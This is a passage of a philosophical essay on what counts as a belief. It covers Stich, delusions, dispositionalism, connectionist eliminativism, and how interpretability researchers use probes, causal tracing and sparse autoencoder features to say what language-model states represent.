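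Beliefs, he says, are "inferentially promiscuous": given suitable further beliefs, almost any belief can lead to almost any other. A linguist who believes that English has a certain rule, and that Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken if it does, will probably conclude that Chomsky is seriously mistaken. An ordinary speaker may have the same rule stored in her language system and believe the same conditional, but she will not draw that conclusion. Inference from beliefs to subdoxastic states is just as limited. A viewer could come to *believe* that a dot is out of place on her retina by reading an instrument or trusting a friend, but neither would put her visual system into the state that registers the displacement.

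### Are the stimulations of the retina beliefs?

Gilbert Harman had drawn the boundary of belief much more widely. As Stich reconstructs the argument, it goes like this:

1. We judge how far away things are from cues such as texture and overlapping surfaces, and this is a kind of inference.
2. The inference starts from the stimulation of the retina.
3. Only beliefs can take part in inferences.
4. Therefore the stimulations of the retina are beliefs.

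Stich is willing to accept the first two steps. He leaves it to psychologists to find out whether the processes behind perception are enough like ordinary reasoning to be called "inference", and he thought the early evidence was promising. He rejects the third step, arguing that if perception does involve inference, then inference also relates states that aren't beliefs.

Stich thinks there is a real difference between the two groups of states, so the dispute is not just about the word "belief". If psychologists adopted Harman's usage, they would have to invent a new term for the states we now call beliefs. Harman also had trouble saying what the perceiver believes. It can't be that her retina is being stimulated in a certain way, because most people know nothing about their retinas. Harman suggested that it may be impossible to put the content into words. Stich finds it easy to state. The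 content might be that a certain dot is five seconds of arc further towards the nose in the left eye. The perceiver's visual system represents this, but she doesn't believe it.

That seems right, but Stich's account of representation makes the boundary less sharp than he needs. For him, a state represents that *p* if it resembles the belief that *p* in its causes, its inferences or its other effects, and he requires no minimum resemblance. We could then imagine a series of states running from a rule of grammar to a full belief, each a little better connected than the last.

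### How much integration is enough?

Stich says only that subdoxastic states are "largely" isolated. He can't require beliefs to be completely integrated, because nobody draws every conclusion that follows from what they believe. The first of his nine imaginary men, who has lost only the ability to chain conditionals together, plainly still has beliefs. It is much more doubtful that a man who could draw no inferences at all would have them, even if he went on answering questions. There is no obvious reason why beliefs should disappear at one particular man in between.

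Fred Dretske thought that a state can represent something without being a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide the bacteria down, away from surface water whose oxygen would poison them. Dretske thought that the magnets represent the direction of safer water, but that an organism can believe something only if it has an integrated set of such systems, acquired partly by learning, that it can use to guide its behaviour. He regarded how rich the set must be as a question of terminology.

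The answer also depends on whether we count the conclusions a person could draw from a state or only those she actually draws. A belief owes much of its promiscuity to a single pattern of inference, from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". Given the right conditional, any sentence a person can use in this pattern can lead her to any conclusion. Mrs. T, for example, would conclude that McKinley was buried in Ohio if someone gave her the right conditional. So her state passes the 1978 test, but so does Paul's sentence about negentropy flowers, which common sense hardly counts as a belief. If we count only actual conclusions, Mrs. T's state leads to almost none, while a rule of grammar presumably contributes to her beliefs whenever somebody speaks to her. Promiscuity is therefore a good test of whether a state can be used in general reasoning, but a poor test of whether the person understands it.

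### Delusions

A rule of grammar lacks both access and integration, so it can't show which matters more. Delusions often have access without much integration. Patients report them sincerely and with conviction, but may not connect them with anything else they think or do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) mentions a woman who said in a single interview that her husband had died four years earlier and been cremated, and that he was a patient in the same hospital as her. People with Capgras delusion may worry about the person they say is missing and yet flirt with the supposed impostor.

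Gregory Currie and Jon Jureidini concluded that delusions are more like imaginings, which don't have to agree with what a person believes. Lisa Bortolotti disagrees, and points out in *In Defence of Modest Doxasticism About Delusions* (2011) that many delusions are not isolated. Some Capgras patients are violent towards the supposed impostor, and some go on to conclude that their whole family or village consists of replicas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who believed that he had a second head, which belonged to his wife's gynaecologist. He attacked it with an axe, then tried to shoot it off, and ended up in hospital with gunshot wounds.

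Bortolotti's main reply is that ordinary beliefs are badly integrated too. Hypocrites don't act on what they profess, and a scientist may dismiss evidence against her own theory that she would accept against a rival's. If poor integration stops a delusion from being a belief, it should also stop the hypocrite's and the scientist's views from being beliefs, and hardly anyone wants to say that. This reply is strong against anyone who thinks beliefs must be rational, but weaker against someone willing to say that a superstition that a person never acts on isn't fully a belief either.

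Bortolotti separates believing from imagining by looking at what people go on to do. A film about hostile aliens may frighten us for an evening, whereas people with delusions of persecution move house, change jobs and cut off their friends, sometimes for years. But other patients say that the nurses are poisoning them and still eat the food. Bortolotti suggests that these patients do believe it, and that depression, flattened emotions or conflicting attitudes keep them from acting. One could test this by looking at how they act on their other beliefs. A patient who lacks motivation should be slow to act on those too. If she promptly sends back a glass of sour milk but drinks the "poisoned" soup, it would be much harder to explain her behavior by a lack of motivation.

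Delusions also resist evidence, but Wilkinson (2014) argues that this shouldn't count against their being beliefs. Wilkinson distinguishes "upstream" norms, which concern how a person arrives at a state, from "downstream" norms, which concern what she does with it, and holds that only the downstream norms are part of what it is to believe something. But Wilkinson adds that some patients seem to break the downstream norms too. Delusions also don't always resist evidence completely. Bortolotti quotes a patient who decided that the healthy part of the mind could correct the rest, and designed a "four-step system" to question and replace paranoid thoughts.

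### What does "I am dead" mean?

John Campbell argued that a patient who doesn't draw the usual inferences from her words may not mean by them what we do. Ohlhorst sets out the argument in *Rationalism*, a handbook chapter on this view. We can make sense of someone as having beliefs only if we assume that she is broadly rational. A woman with Cotard delusion says "I am dead" while she walks about and talks. If she means what we mean by "dead", we seem unable to understand her. It is more charitable to suppose that she uses the word differently, so that for her "I am dead" no longer implies "I have stopped breathing".

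Campbell borrowed an idea from Wittgenstein to explain how this could happen. We take some propositions, called "hinges", for granted in all our reasoning, and they help to settle what our words mean. "I am alive" is normally a hinge. Campbell suggested that in the Cotard patient "I am dead" has replaced it, and that she adjusts everything else to fit.

Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie object that we understand these patients quite well. It is hard to say what a man with Capgras delusion believes, if not that an impostor has replaced his wife. Patients often admit that they would find the same story absurd from anyone else, so they haven't forgotten what the words usually mean. A new hinge should also change nearly everything a person thinks, yet some patients keep up an ordinary life alongside the delusion, which psychiatrists call double bookkeeping.

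Ohlhorst defends the hinges by narrowing them. The Cotard patient's hinge is about herself alone, so she can still think that other dead people don't breathe and treat her own case as an exception. But on this version "dead" has changed its meaning in one application at most, and Ohlhorst accepts that the patient doesn't speak a profoundly different language.

What actual patients say also suggests that "dead" keeps most of its usual connections for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a report on a woman known as LU, who insisted that she had died about two weeks before. She was anxious to learn whether the hospital was heaven, and when asked how she had died, she guessed flu. LU still connected death with a date, a cause and an afterlife, whereas Mrs. T couldn't say what dying was. If a word can lose its meaning when someone loses the inferences connected with it, Mrs. T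 is a much better example than the patients Campbell had in mind.

### Held for one purpose and missing for another

Double bookkeeping is an extreme form of something common, which philosophers call fragmented or compartmentalised belief. Suppose a cook always puts the rice on eighteen minutes before dinner, but when a neighbour asks how long rice takes, she says she does not know. The information is available to her when she cooks but not when she answers questions. Fragmented beliefs differ from a rule of grammar because a person can usually join the fragments. The cook could imagine making dinner, notice when she reaches for the rice, and tell her neighbour the answer. As with Hess's men, it is debatable whether she would then be reporting an old belief or forming a new one.

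Memory experiments provide a more isolated kind of fragment. Someone learns a list of word pairs such as "bird/truck", and two weeks later can't recall them. If she relearns the same pairs faster than she first learned them, she has kept something, but it helps only with relearning them. Few people would say she still believes "bird" went with "truck".

Sometimes the fragments conflict. V. S. Ramachandran described a woman, FD, who said she could walk and clap her hands although a stroke had paralysed her left side. Neil Levy argues that she believed this and also believed, or at least strongly suspected, that her arm was badly impaired. People with her condition often avoid tasks in which failure would have serious consequences, and may admit that the arm "has always been weaker". Critics reply that the damage to FD's brain may have left her unaware of the paralysis. If so, whatever leads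 such patients to avoid the tasks is closer to a subdoxastic state than to a second belief.

How easily a theory can allow for such conflicts depends on how it takes the mind to store beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts sentences with maps. If we move a mountain on a map, its distance from every town changes at once, so one map can't easily contradict itself, and a person with conflicting beliefs would need several maps. If beliefs are more like sentences, she can change one and leave the others as they were until she works out the consequences, so we should expect fragmentation whenever she doesn't work them out.

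### Dispositions or representations

Eric Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist, explains belief in terms of a person's dispositions rather than a stored item. In his blog post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), believing that there is beer in the fridge means fitting a profile of dispositions that people commonly associate with that belief, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer. The profile includes feelings and inferences as well as behaviour, so a person can hold an opinion without expressing it.

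A person can partly fit such a profile. The patient who fears the nurses but eats their food has some of the dispositions of a believer and lacks others. On Schwitzgebel's view, she is in between believing and not believing, and it is best to describe her dispositions in more detail, as we might give a man's height when he is neither clearly tall nor clearly not. Robert Stalnaker said something similar about a child who has learned to say "Daddy is a doctor". At first she can rule out only a few of the possibilities that the sentence excludes, and at some stage she "half" believes it. Mrs. T changed in the opposite direction, gradually losing the ability to rule out possibilities that her own sentence excluded.

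Bortolotti finds the idea of partial belief plausible but worries about how useful it is in practice. Doctors and courts may need to decide whether a patient is responsible for an action or can refuse treatment, and they often take her beliefs into account. Telling them that she half believes something doesn't help them much. However, Bortolotti allows that responsibility might come in degrees too.

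Representationalists think that a list of dispositions leaves out what explains those dispositions. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) use psychologists' generalisations about how people acquire, store and change beliefs to decide which structured mental representations count as beliefs. On this view, whether a Capgras patient believes what he says is an empirical question. If his mind stores "My wife is an impostor" the way it stores his other beliefs, he may believe it fully even though fear, habit or affection prevents most of the usual effects. A dispositionalist would say that once we know everything the man is disposed to do, think and feel, there is nothing more to find out about whether he believes it.

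In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel objects that representationalists assume too much about how the mind is built. We believe that there are fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten, fewer than eleven and so on, but we probably don't store each of these beliefs separately. Representationalists usually answer that we store only the belief that there are eight, and implicitly believe whatever we could quickly derive from it. This works for the planets, but it makes implicit belief depend on how fast someone can reason. By the end Mrs. T could derive almost nothing, so on this view she would have had one explicit belief and hardly any implicit ones.

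The table applies each account to the three cases.

| Account | Mrs. T | A Capgras patient | A rule of grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and integration (Stich) | A belief, since she can report it and reason from it if given premises, though perhaps not the belief she once had | He can report it, so it depends on how freely he can reason from it | Not a belief |
| Whatever takes part in inference (Harman) | A belief | A belief if he infers anything from it | A belief if the language system infers from it |
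| Rational interpretation (Campbell) | Her words may have lost their usual meaning | A belief, but "impostor" may not mean what we mean by it | No verdict, since the speaker says nothing that expresses it |
| Sincere endorsement (Bortolotti) | Probably a belief, though she can't give reasons for it | A belief, if a badly integrated one | Not a belief, since the speaker doesn't endorse it |
| Dispositions (Schwitzgebel) | In between: she asserts it but would be surprised by almost nothing that conflicts with it | Often in between, depending on what he does and feels | Not a belief, since she has almost none of the dispositions of someone who believes the rule |
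| Stored representations (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum) | A belief if her mind still stores it as it stores other beliefs | A belief on the same condition, even if he rarely acts on it | Not a belief, even if the mind stores it, unless it follows the same generalisations as beliefs |

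## If sameness of belief is a matter of degree, can a science use it?

A psychologist might propose a law that people who believe a man was assassinated also believe he is dead. If sameness of belief is a matter of degree, and which similarities count depends on the conversation, it isn't clear whom the law covers. It seems to cover Mrs. T in the story of the red and green buttons, but not in the interview. In 1983 Stich concluded that a science of the mind should classify mental states without using the contents of beliefs.

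He already had another reason for this, the autonomy argument, which he first published in 1978. As Stich restates it in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Psychologists should explain behaviour only by properties that depend on a person's present internal physical state, so that an exact physical duplicate would share them.
2. The ordinary contents of beliefs depend on other things too.
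3. Therefore psychologists shouldn't explain behaviour by the ordinary contents of beliefs.

The second premise rests on cases like Twin Earth, where exact duplicates think about different things.

Burge and others rejected the first premise, arguing that psychologists don't limit themselves to what duplicates share and shouldn't. Other critics denied that common sense always treats the duplicates' beliefs as different in content. Fodor accepted both premises and proposed narrow content as a replacement. Stich replied that judgements about narrow content would be just as vague and context-dependent as judgements about ordinary content, because Fodor built one out of the other.

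### One rule, with and without content

Stich's alternative was the syntactic theory of mind. A theorist who adopts it begins with a set of formulas like those of logic, which needn't mean anything. She supposes that each person has internal states that can be paired with the formulas so that the causal relations among the states match the formal relations among the formulas. The pairing can differ from one brain to another. She then looks for rules that connect these states with stimuli, with one another, and with bodily movements.

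Here is a familiar rule of reasoning in both styles:

- **With content:** If someone believes that if p then q, and comes to believe that p, she will typically come to believe that q.
- **Without content:** If someone has a belief-like state paired with the formula A → B, and comes to have one paired with A, she will come to have one paired with B.

Both versions predict that a traveller will expect a delay if she thinks snow in the mountains will delay her train and then hears that it has snowed. But only the second version clearly covers Mrs. T's conclusion that McKinley is buried in Ohio. To apply the first, a psychologist would have to say that Mrs. T believes McKinley was assassinated, and most people deny that she believes this. According to Aydede, Stich expected the second version to have the same advantage with young children, animals and people from very different cultures, whose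 beliefs we find hard to put into our own words. The theorist would write new rules for people like Dave, who reason differently.

The theory also separates states that people ordinarily group together. Stich wanted to classify states by what he called "fat" syntax, which includes their links to stimuli and behaviour as well as to one another, so the blind woman's belief about the cat and the sighted woman's count as different. Stich accepts this result because he assumes that the mind works like a computer that responds only to the form of its symbols. If so, the two women's states will behave differently, and grouping them by content will obscure the difference.

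### The same trouble without content

Aydede argues that the syntactic theory has the same problems that Stich wanted to escape. Rules of logic alone don't distinguish Mrs. T's state from one about a promotion, so the theorist needs more specific rules, which she no longer follows and a small child may not follow yet. If such rules determine which state a person is in, the theory can clearly identify the states only of people whose minds are organised much like ours.

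Stich also allows a state to count as an instance of a type if it obeys a substantial number of the rules, without saying how many. That makes syntactic sameness a matter of degree as well. Stich could reply that the theorist can write different rules for unfamiliar subjects, but Aydede asks why a psychologist who uses content can't do the same. Anthropologists routinely describe the beliefs of people whose outlook is very different from their own. Aydede also thinks a syntactic theorist would have to rely on content to discover her rules.

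Despite the objection, Stich keeps some of what he hoped to gain, because a theorist can still describe how Mrs. T reasons. To explain the conclusion about Ohio, the theorist needs to know only that the same symbol occurs in both of Mrs. T's premises, without having to match it with a symbol in anyone else's head. But the theorist can't say whether Mrs. T is in the same state as a healthy person, or as Mrs. T was in 1901, without deciding how similar their other states have to be.

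### Sciences that manage with resemblance

Perhaps a science can work with degrees of similarity between beliefs. In *Replies to Critics*, Stich takes up a suggestion by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith that talk of mental representation works like a scientific model. Scientists often study a simple imaginary system because it resembles a complicated real one. They may leave it unclear which features should match, or how closely, and may change their minds about this later. Stich observes that such vagueness usually causes no trouble in physics, chemistry or biology, so there is no reason to expect trouble in psychology.

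He had also seen psychologists succeed with the notions he had told them to drop. Some had found surprising errors in how people form beliefs and preferences. Others had studied how children come to understand what other people believe, and why autistic children often don't. He knew little of this work when he wrote his 1983 book, and much of it didn't exist yet. He "rather naïvely" assumed that all serious psychology would turn into computational theories.

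This is strong evidence that a science can use a graded notion of belief, but it doesn't show that the notion suits every purpose. Psychologists comparing healthy adults can usually ignore cases like Mrs. T's, because their subjects' related beliefs are similar enough. The vagueness returns when they study someone who has lost most of those beliefs.

Psychologists may also mean different things by "content". Robert Cummins argued that the content in computational theories isn't the kind that people ascribe in everyday life. On Egan's (2009) account of these theories, a state of the visual system represents whatever distant property it tracks. Stich points out that Mrs. T's memory loss would barely affect that tracking. A scientist modelling her vision could assign its states the same contents before and after her illness, while her family said her beliefs had changed beyond recognition.

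### A network without separate beliefs

The arguments so far concern how to classify beliefs and leave open whether beliefs exist. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if human memory is a certain kind of neural network, then eliminativism about beliefs, the view that there are none, is true. They did not try to show that memory is such a network.

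A mistaken theory can still be about real things. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but Copernicus's theory still included them. Scientists once thought heat was a fluid called caloric, and they concluded that caloric didn't exist because nothing in the later theory was enough like it. Ramsey and colleagues therefore had to show that such a network contains nothing sufficiently like a belief, and they admitted that this would be a judgement call.

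In their view, everyday psychology treats beliefs as states that have a meaning, that are separate from one another, and that have effects. They call this combination propositional modularity. It makes sense to say, for example, that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten that the car keys were in the refrigerator, and having forgotten nothing else. (He could only have had this belief if he knew something about cars, keys and refrigerators, so separateness in this sense is compatible with some holism.)

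Beliefs should also be able to act separately. Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have used either belief or both, and we ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which he used.

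Ramsey and colleagues then built a network in which they thought there could be no such fact. Network A had sixteen input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. Each input unit was on (1) or off (0). The first eight coded an animal and the other eight an attribute, as in these examples:

| Proposition | Animal | Attribute | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | True |
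| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | True |
| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | True |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | False |

They trained the network on ten true propositions and six false ones using backpropagation, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error in the output. They stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither was in its training set.

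No part of the network stands for the proposition that dogs have fur. "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have fur" each switch on eight input units, six of them shared, so most of the weights that help produce one answer also help produce the other. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one proposition had an effect.

Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network, Network B, on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no single difference corresponded to the new proposition. Both networks contain the information that dogs have fur, as would countless others trained on slightly different lists. But they could find no shared property of these networks' weights and units that could be used in a scientific law. Everyday psychology, by contrast, treats the people who believe that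 dogs have fur as a natural group.

The training set makes this conclusion less surprising. All sixteen propositions fit a single pattern, in which dogs and cats have fur, paws, fleas and legs, while fish have scales, fins and gills. The answers to the two new propositions fit it too. A network could answer correctly by sorting the animals and the attributes into two groups and checking whether they match. If Network A learned to do this, it didn't need to store sixteen separate facts, and we can infer little from it about a network that has to learn facts that follow no pattern, such as where Henry's keys are.

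### Replies to the network argument

Some critics doubted that anyone could train such a network on thousands of propositions. Language models have since settled that point, because they are trained networks that can answer questions about a vast range of facts. But Ramsey and colleagues' argument didn't depend on it, because they only claimed what would follow if memory worked this way.

Another suggestion was that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network receives that proposition. In Network A the pattern was (21, 75, 73, 12), which differs from the pattern for any other proposition. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last, whereas a network has only one pattern of activity at a time. Most readers, for example, have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, usually without thinking about it.

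The belief might instead be the network's lasting disposition to produce that pattern. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that such a disposition lasts, but denied that it can act separately from the network's other dispositions. They saw no way to say that, when the network responds to one proposition, its disposition towards a second plays a part but its disposition towards a third does not.

Andy Clark proposed that a belief causes an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and calls an ambulance wouldn't have called if she hadn't believed there was a crash, but would have called even if she hadn't believed that cats have fur. Stich's 1991 reply, *Do True Believers Exist?*, uses Clouseau as a counterexample. Suppose Clouseau reached his conclusion using only his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and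 reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train had no effect. This problem arises whenever someone has several good reasons for the same conclusion, which is often.

Other philosophers doubt that everyday psychology makes any claim about how the mind stores beliefs. Bogdan (2015) describes it as a social practice of using and sharing information about other people, which isn't committed to any particular design of the mind. Dispositionalists can say much the same. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* compares the case to quantum physics, which doesn't vindicate our everyday view of tables and chairs but doesn't imply that there are none. This is a good reply to anyone who infers that there are no beliefs merely because scientists can't find them in a network. But Ramsey and colleagues claim that everyday psychology implies that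 beliefs are separate states, and that such networks conflict with this. The reply works against them only if everyday psychology doesn't imply that.

### Could the beliefs be there but hard to find?

The most important reply for language models is that a network may store its beliefs separately in a way nobody has noticed. A word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who understood the system could erase only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they couldn't rule out something similar in their networks, and that finding it would seriously undermine their argument. They thought it was up to their critics to show that it was likely.

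Two of Network B's input units are on for "eggs" and for no other attribute. We could make the network reject "Fish have eggs", and leave its other sixteen answers exactly as they were, by changing only the eight weights from those units to the hidden units. The network would then have lost just one piece of information, like Henry after his nap. This is an accident of the coding, and it wouldn't work for "Dogs have fur", because every input unit that proposition uses is also used by others. It also doesn't show that the information was stored in those eight weights, since the network might have accepted "Fish have eggs" without them.

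Researchers have since isolated many features in much larger networks. This makes it harder to maintain that a trained network's hidden units contain nothing we can interpret, which was one of the conditions Ramsey and colleagues placed on their models. These features are weaker evidence that networks contain separate beliefs. A direction in Network A that distinguished fish from dogs and cats would have a meaning, but it would contribute to the answer to every question about fish, so it wouldn't be the belief that fish have scales. As Chalmers points out, even finding active features for all the concepts in a thought doesn't tell us which thought it is.

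A feature's activity also lasts only while the network processes a text, so the point about kangaroos still applies. To find lasting beliefs, researchers would have to identify something in the weights that activates the right features on the right occasions, and show that they could change it without changing much else.

Features could still help with the Clouseau case. Suppose a model knows that the hotel is closed and that the train isn't running, and concludes that the butler is lying. If researchers could find a separate state for each fact, they could see which was active and then suppress it. The model might still reach its conclusion by using the other fact, as Clouseau might have. But the researchers would have a record of what was active the first time, which Clark's test doesn't use. Such evidence would count directly against the claim that it makes no sense to ask which belief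 had an effect in a network.

### Stich's second thoughts

Stich came to think that no discovery about networks could complete the argument for eliminativism. Even if everyday psychology is badly wrong about beliefs, it doesn't follow that there are none. We also need to know whether the word "belief" still refers to anything when much of what people say about beliefs is false.

On a simple description theory of reference, a scientific theory's term refers only to things that fit most of the theory's description of them. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich objects that if a few mistakes are enough to leave a term without a reference, probably nothing posited by our current theories exists. On the causal-historical theory, which William Lycan favoured, a word can go on referring to something that people have described very badly. But it is then hard to see why phlogiston, the substance that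 chemists once thought burning things gave off, doesn't exist, since we could say that it was oxygen and that the chemists were wrong about it.

In 1990 Ramsey and colleagues thought the right theory must lie somewhere between these two. A year later Stich doubted that there was a right theory for such cases. Philosophers test theories of reference against people's intuitions, and most people he asked had no clear intuition about whether a term refers when they imagined that the theory containing it was seriously wrong. If there is no right theory, "There are no beliefs" may be neither true nor false. Stich admitted that he had too little data to prove this. He added that even if the sentence were true, it would matter little, because the relation we call reference is only one of many possible relations between words and things, and under some of the others "belief" would still pick something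 out.

Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, questioned an earlier step in the eliminativists' argument, the assumption that everyday psychology is a theory, with claims that could be false. The term "folk psychology" has several meanings, and on some of them it refers to something that contains no claims. Instructions for tying one's shoes, for example, may work well or badly, but they aren't true or false. If people predict one another's behaviour using something more like instructions than a theory, scientists can't show it to be false.

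The status of the autonomy argument is less clear. In a review of Stich's *Collected Papers, Volume 1*, Bermúdez complained that Stich had never explained why it no longer convinced him. Bermúdez couldn't see what role everyday notions of belief could have in cognitive science if the mind responds only to the form of its symbols and form doesn't correspond to content. The success of psychologists who talk about beliefs, which Stich cites in his reply to Egan, is a reason to reject the argument's conclusion. But Stich doesn't say there which premise is false, and he calls that success a puzzle.

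He offers two possible solutions. Scientists may be better at working with vague notions than he used to think, or their notion of content may not be the everyday one after all. He also came to distrust his account of the everyday notion, because later research suggested that other people's intuitions often differ from philosophers'.

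## What do researchers go by when they say what a model's feature represents?

Interpretability researchers rely on some notion of content whenever they label a feature. They may say that one direction in a model's activations represents the Golden Gate Bridge and another represents sadness. Chalmers points out that most philosophical theories of mental content appeal to information, use, or both, and that researchers' methods rely on the same two things.

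According to an information principle, a state represents whatever it carries information about, at least under suitable conditions. If a unit in a network usually becomes active when the input concerns cats, that suggests it represents cats. Fodor's causal theory and the teleosemantic theories work roughly like this. According to a use principle, what a state represents depends on what it brings about. If amplifying the unit makes the model write about cats, that also suggests it represents cats. Inferential role theories rely on this second principle. Chalmers says that few people expect either principle to be enough alone. The information principle suits perception better than abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, and the use principle often fails to decide between several possible contents.

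### A noun mistaken for a verb

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these principles into tests. Suppose the language model BERT wrongly marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. Harding proposes three criteria for such a claim. BERT's activations must carry information about whether a word is a noun or a verb, BERT must use that information to judge sentences, and the activations must be able to misrepresent a word.

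A probe can test for information. Let Z be the part of speech, h the activations, and H a measure of uncertainty in bits. The information that the activations carry is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h).

If half of the test words are nouns and half are verbs, the entropy of the part of speech, H(Z), is 1 bit. If a probe that reads the activations has an average loss of 0.2 bits, the remaining uncertainty H(Z | h) is at most 0.2 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the part of speech. But this doesn't show that BERT computed the part of speech. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* warns that a probe may have learned the task itself. A flexible enough probe could infer that "waltzes" is a noun from information about the neighbouring words.

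To test whether a model uses a piece of information, Harding would remove it from the activations, leave everything else in them alone, and see whether the model does worse. Nobody knows exactly how BERT's later layers read the information, so Harding requires an intervention that makes every plausible probe less certain. Leaving everything else alone is also hard. In "The man with the children ... at us", BERT should prefer "waves" to "wave". Its activations may carry information about which nouns are singular and about which noun goes with the verb. If an intervention damaged both kinds of information, a worse answer wouldn't show which one BERT had been using.

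On Harding's account, the activations would misrepresent "waltzes" if they led the later layers to treat it as they normally treat verbs. One could check this by changing the activations to the pattern for a noun and seeing whether BERT then accepts the sentence.

An effect counts as use only if it is of the right kind. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about the ink at the factory that printed it. Its owner can use it to find her way or to soak up spilled milk. Yetman says it represents the streets because it guides how she moves around them, and nothing she does depends in that way on the ink. She doesn't have to navigate successfully, since it is still a map of Toronto even if she always aligns its compass the wrong way round and reliably gets lost. Similarly, an experimenter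 who alters an activation should check that the output changes in a way that fits the supposed content.

### The Eiffel Tower and the Othello board

Causal tracing relies almost entirely on how the model uses an activation. Chalmers describes a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues gave a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it continued with "Paris". When they corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", it no longer answered "Paris". They then put the original activations back at one place at a time to see which ones restored the answer. Apart from the last layer, certain activations in a middle layer mattered most, which suggests that this layer helps to represent the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. But an activation that represented only Paris might restore the answer too. Ruling that out would require finding out what else produces that activation, or trying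 questions with other answers.

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) combined probes with an intervention. They trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes to read the state of the board from its activations. One probe, for example, detected whether there was a black tile on square e4. To test whether the network used this information, they changed the activations from the pattern for a black tile on e4 to the pattern for a white one. The network then made moves that suited a white tile. The altered activations were false of the actual board, but the network moved as if they were correct, which is what Harding's third criterion requires.

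This is strong evidence that the network represents the board, partly because the change in its moves fits the content so closely. The researchers also had the advantage of knowing what was on every square. As Chalmers notes, a probe for a claim needs examples in which someone already knows whether the claim is true. Someone also has to have thought of looking for that claim.

### From activations to a labelled feature

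A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that finds features without anyone saying in advance what they should represent. Researchers build one in three steps:

1. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one layer.
2. They train the autoencoder to copy each list of activations. It first converts the list into a much longer one, in which nearly every entry has to be zero, and then rebuilds the original from the few that aren't.
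3. They treat each entry in the longer list as a feature. Whenever it is active, it adds its own fixed direction to the rebuilt activations.

Suppose a layer has only two units, and an autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Researchers find that these are active in texts about rivers, money and banks respectively. The activations (2, 2) could then be twice "river" plus twice "money", or twice "bank". The autoencoder tends to use "bank" because that takes one feature instead of two.

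Real autoencoders are far larger. In a 2024 study of the model Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used one with 34 million features. Chalmers reports that only about a hundred of them were active at a time. That is too many features to label by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes one of several systems in which another language model writes the labels.

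Researchers usually label a feature according to the texts that activate it, a method described in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025). They run the model on a large collection of texts, find those that activate the feature most, and ask a second model what these texts have in common. To test the label, they have a third model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passes if the first five activate the feature more on average. This test is lenient, so "bridges" might well pass as a label for a feature that responds strongly only to the Golden Gate Bridge.

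Templeton and colleagues examined both what activates their best-known feature and what it causes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that the feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it, but only weakly to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Here the feature's activations and its effects support the same label, but for other features they often don't.

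### The war feature

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also labeled features by their effects on the output. In one method, they multiplied the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's last layer into scores for words, and took the words with the highest and lowest scores. In another, they amplified the feature while the model processed 32 random passages, and recorded which words became more or less likely. In both methods, a second model turned the list of words into a label.

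The researchers tested a label by amplifying the feature while the model completed openings like "I think". They did the same with two randomly chosen features, then asked a judge model which of the three sets of completions fitted the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of features from the model Gemma 2, the judge picked the right set 49% of the time with labels written from activating texts, and 57% and 55% of the time with the two kinds of label written from the feature's effects. Labels from activating texts usually predicted better what would activate a feature. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally worked best on both tests.

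One feature responded mainly to sentences about competition in business and finance. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified it, the model wrote about war. Someone who goes by the information a feature carries would label it "business competition", while someone who goes by how the model uses it would label it "war". The researchers conclude that it promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

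Suppose a news story begins, "After the third offer, the two buyers were in a bidding ...". The feature is active because the text is about rival offers, and it makes "war" more likely to come next. A label that combines these two facts describes the feature well. But the label describes a habit of word choice, and it would be odd to turn it into a "that" clause, because the model doesn't have to represent that anyone is at war, or even that business resembles war.

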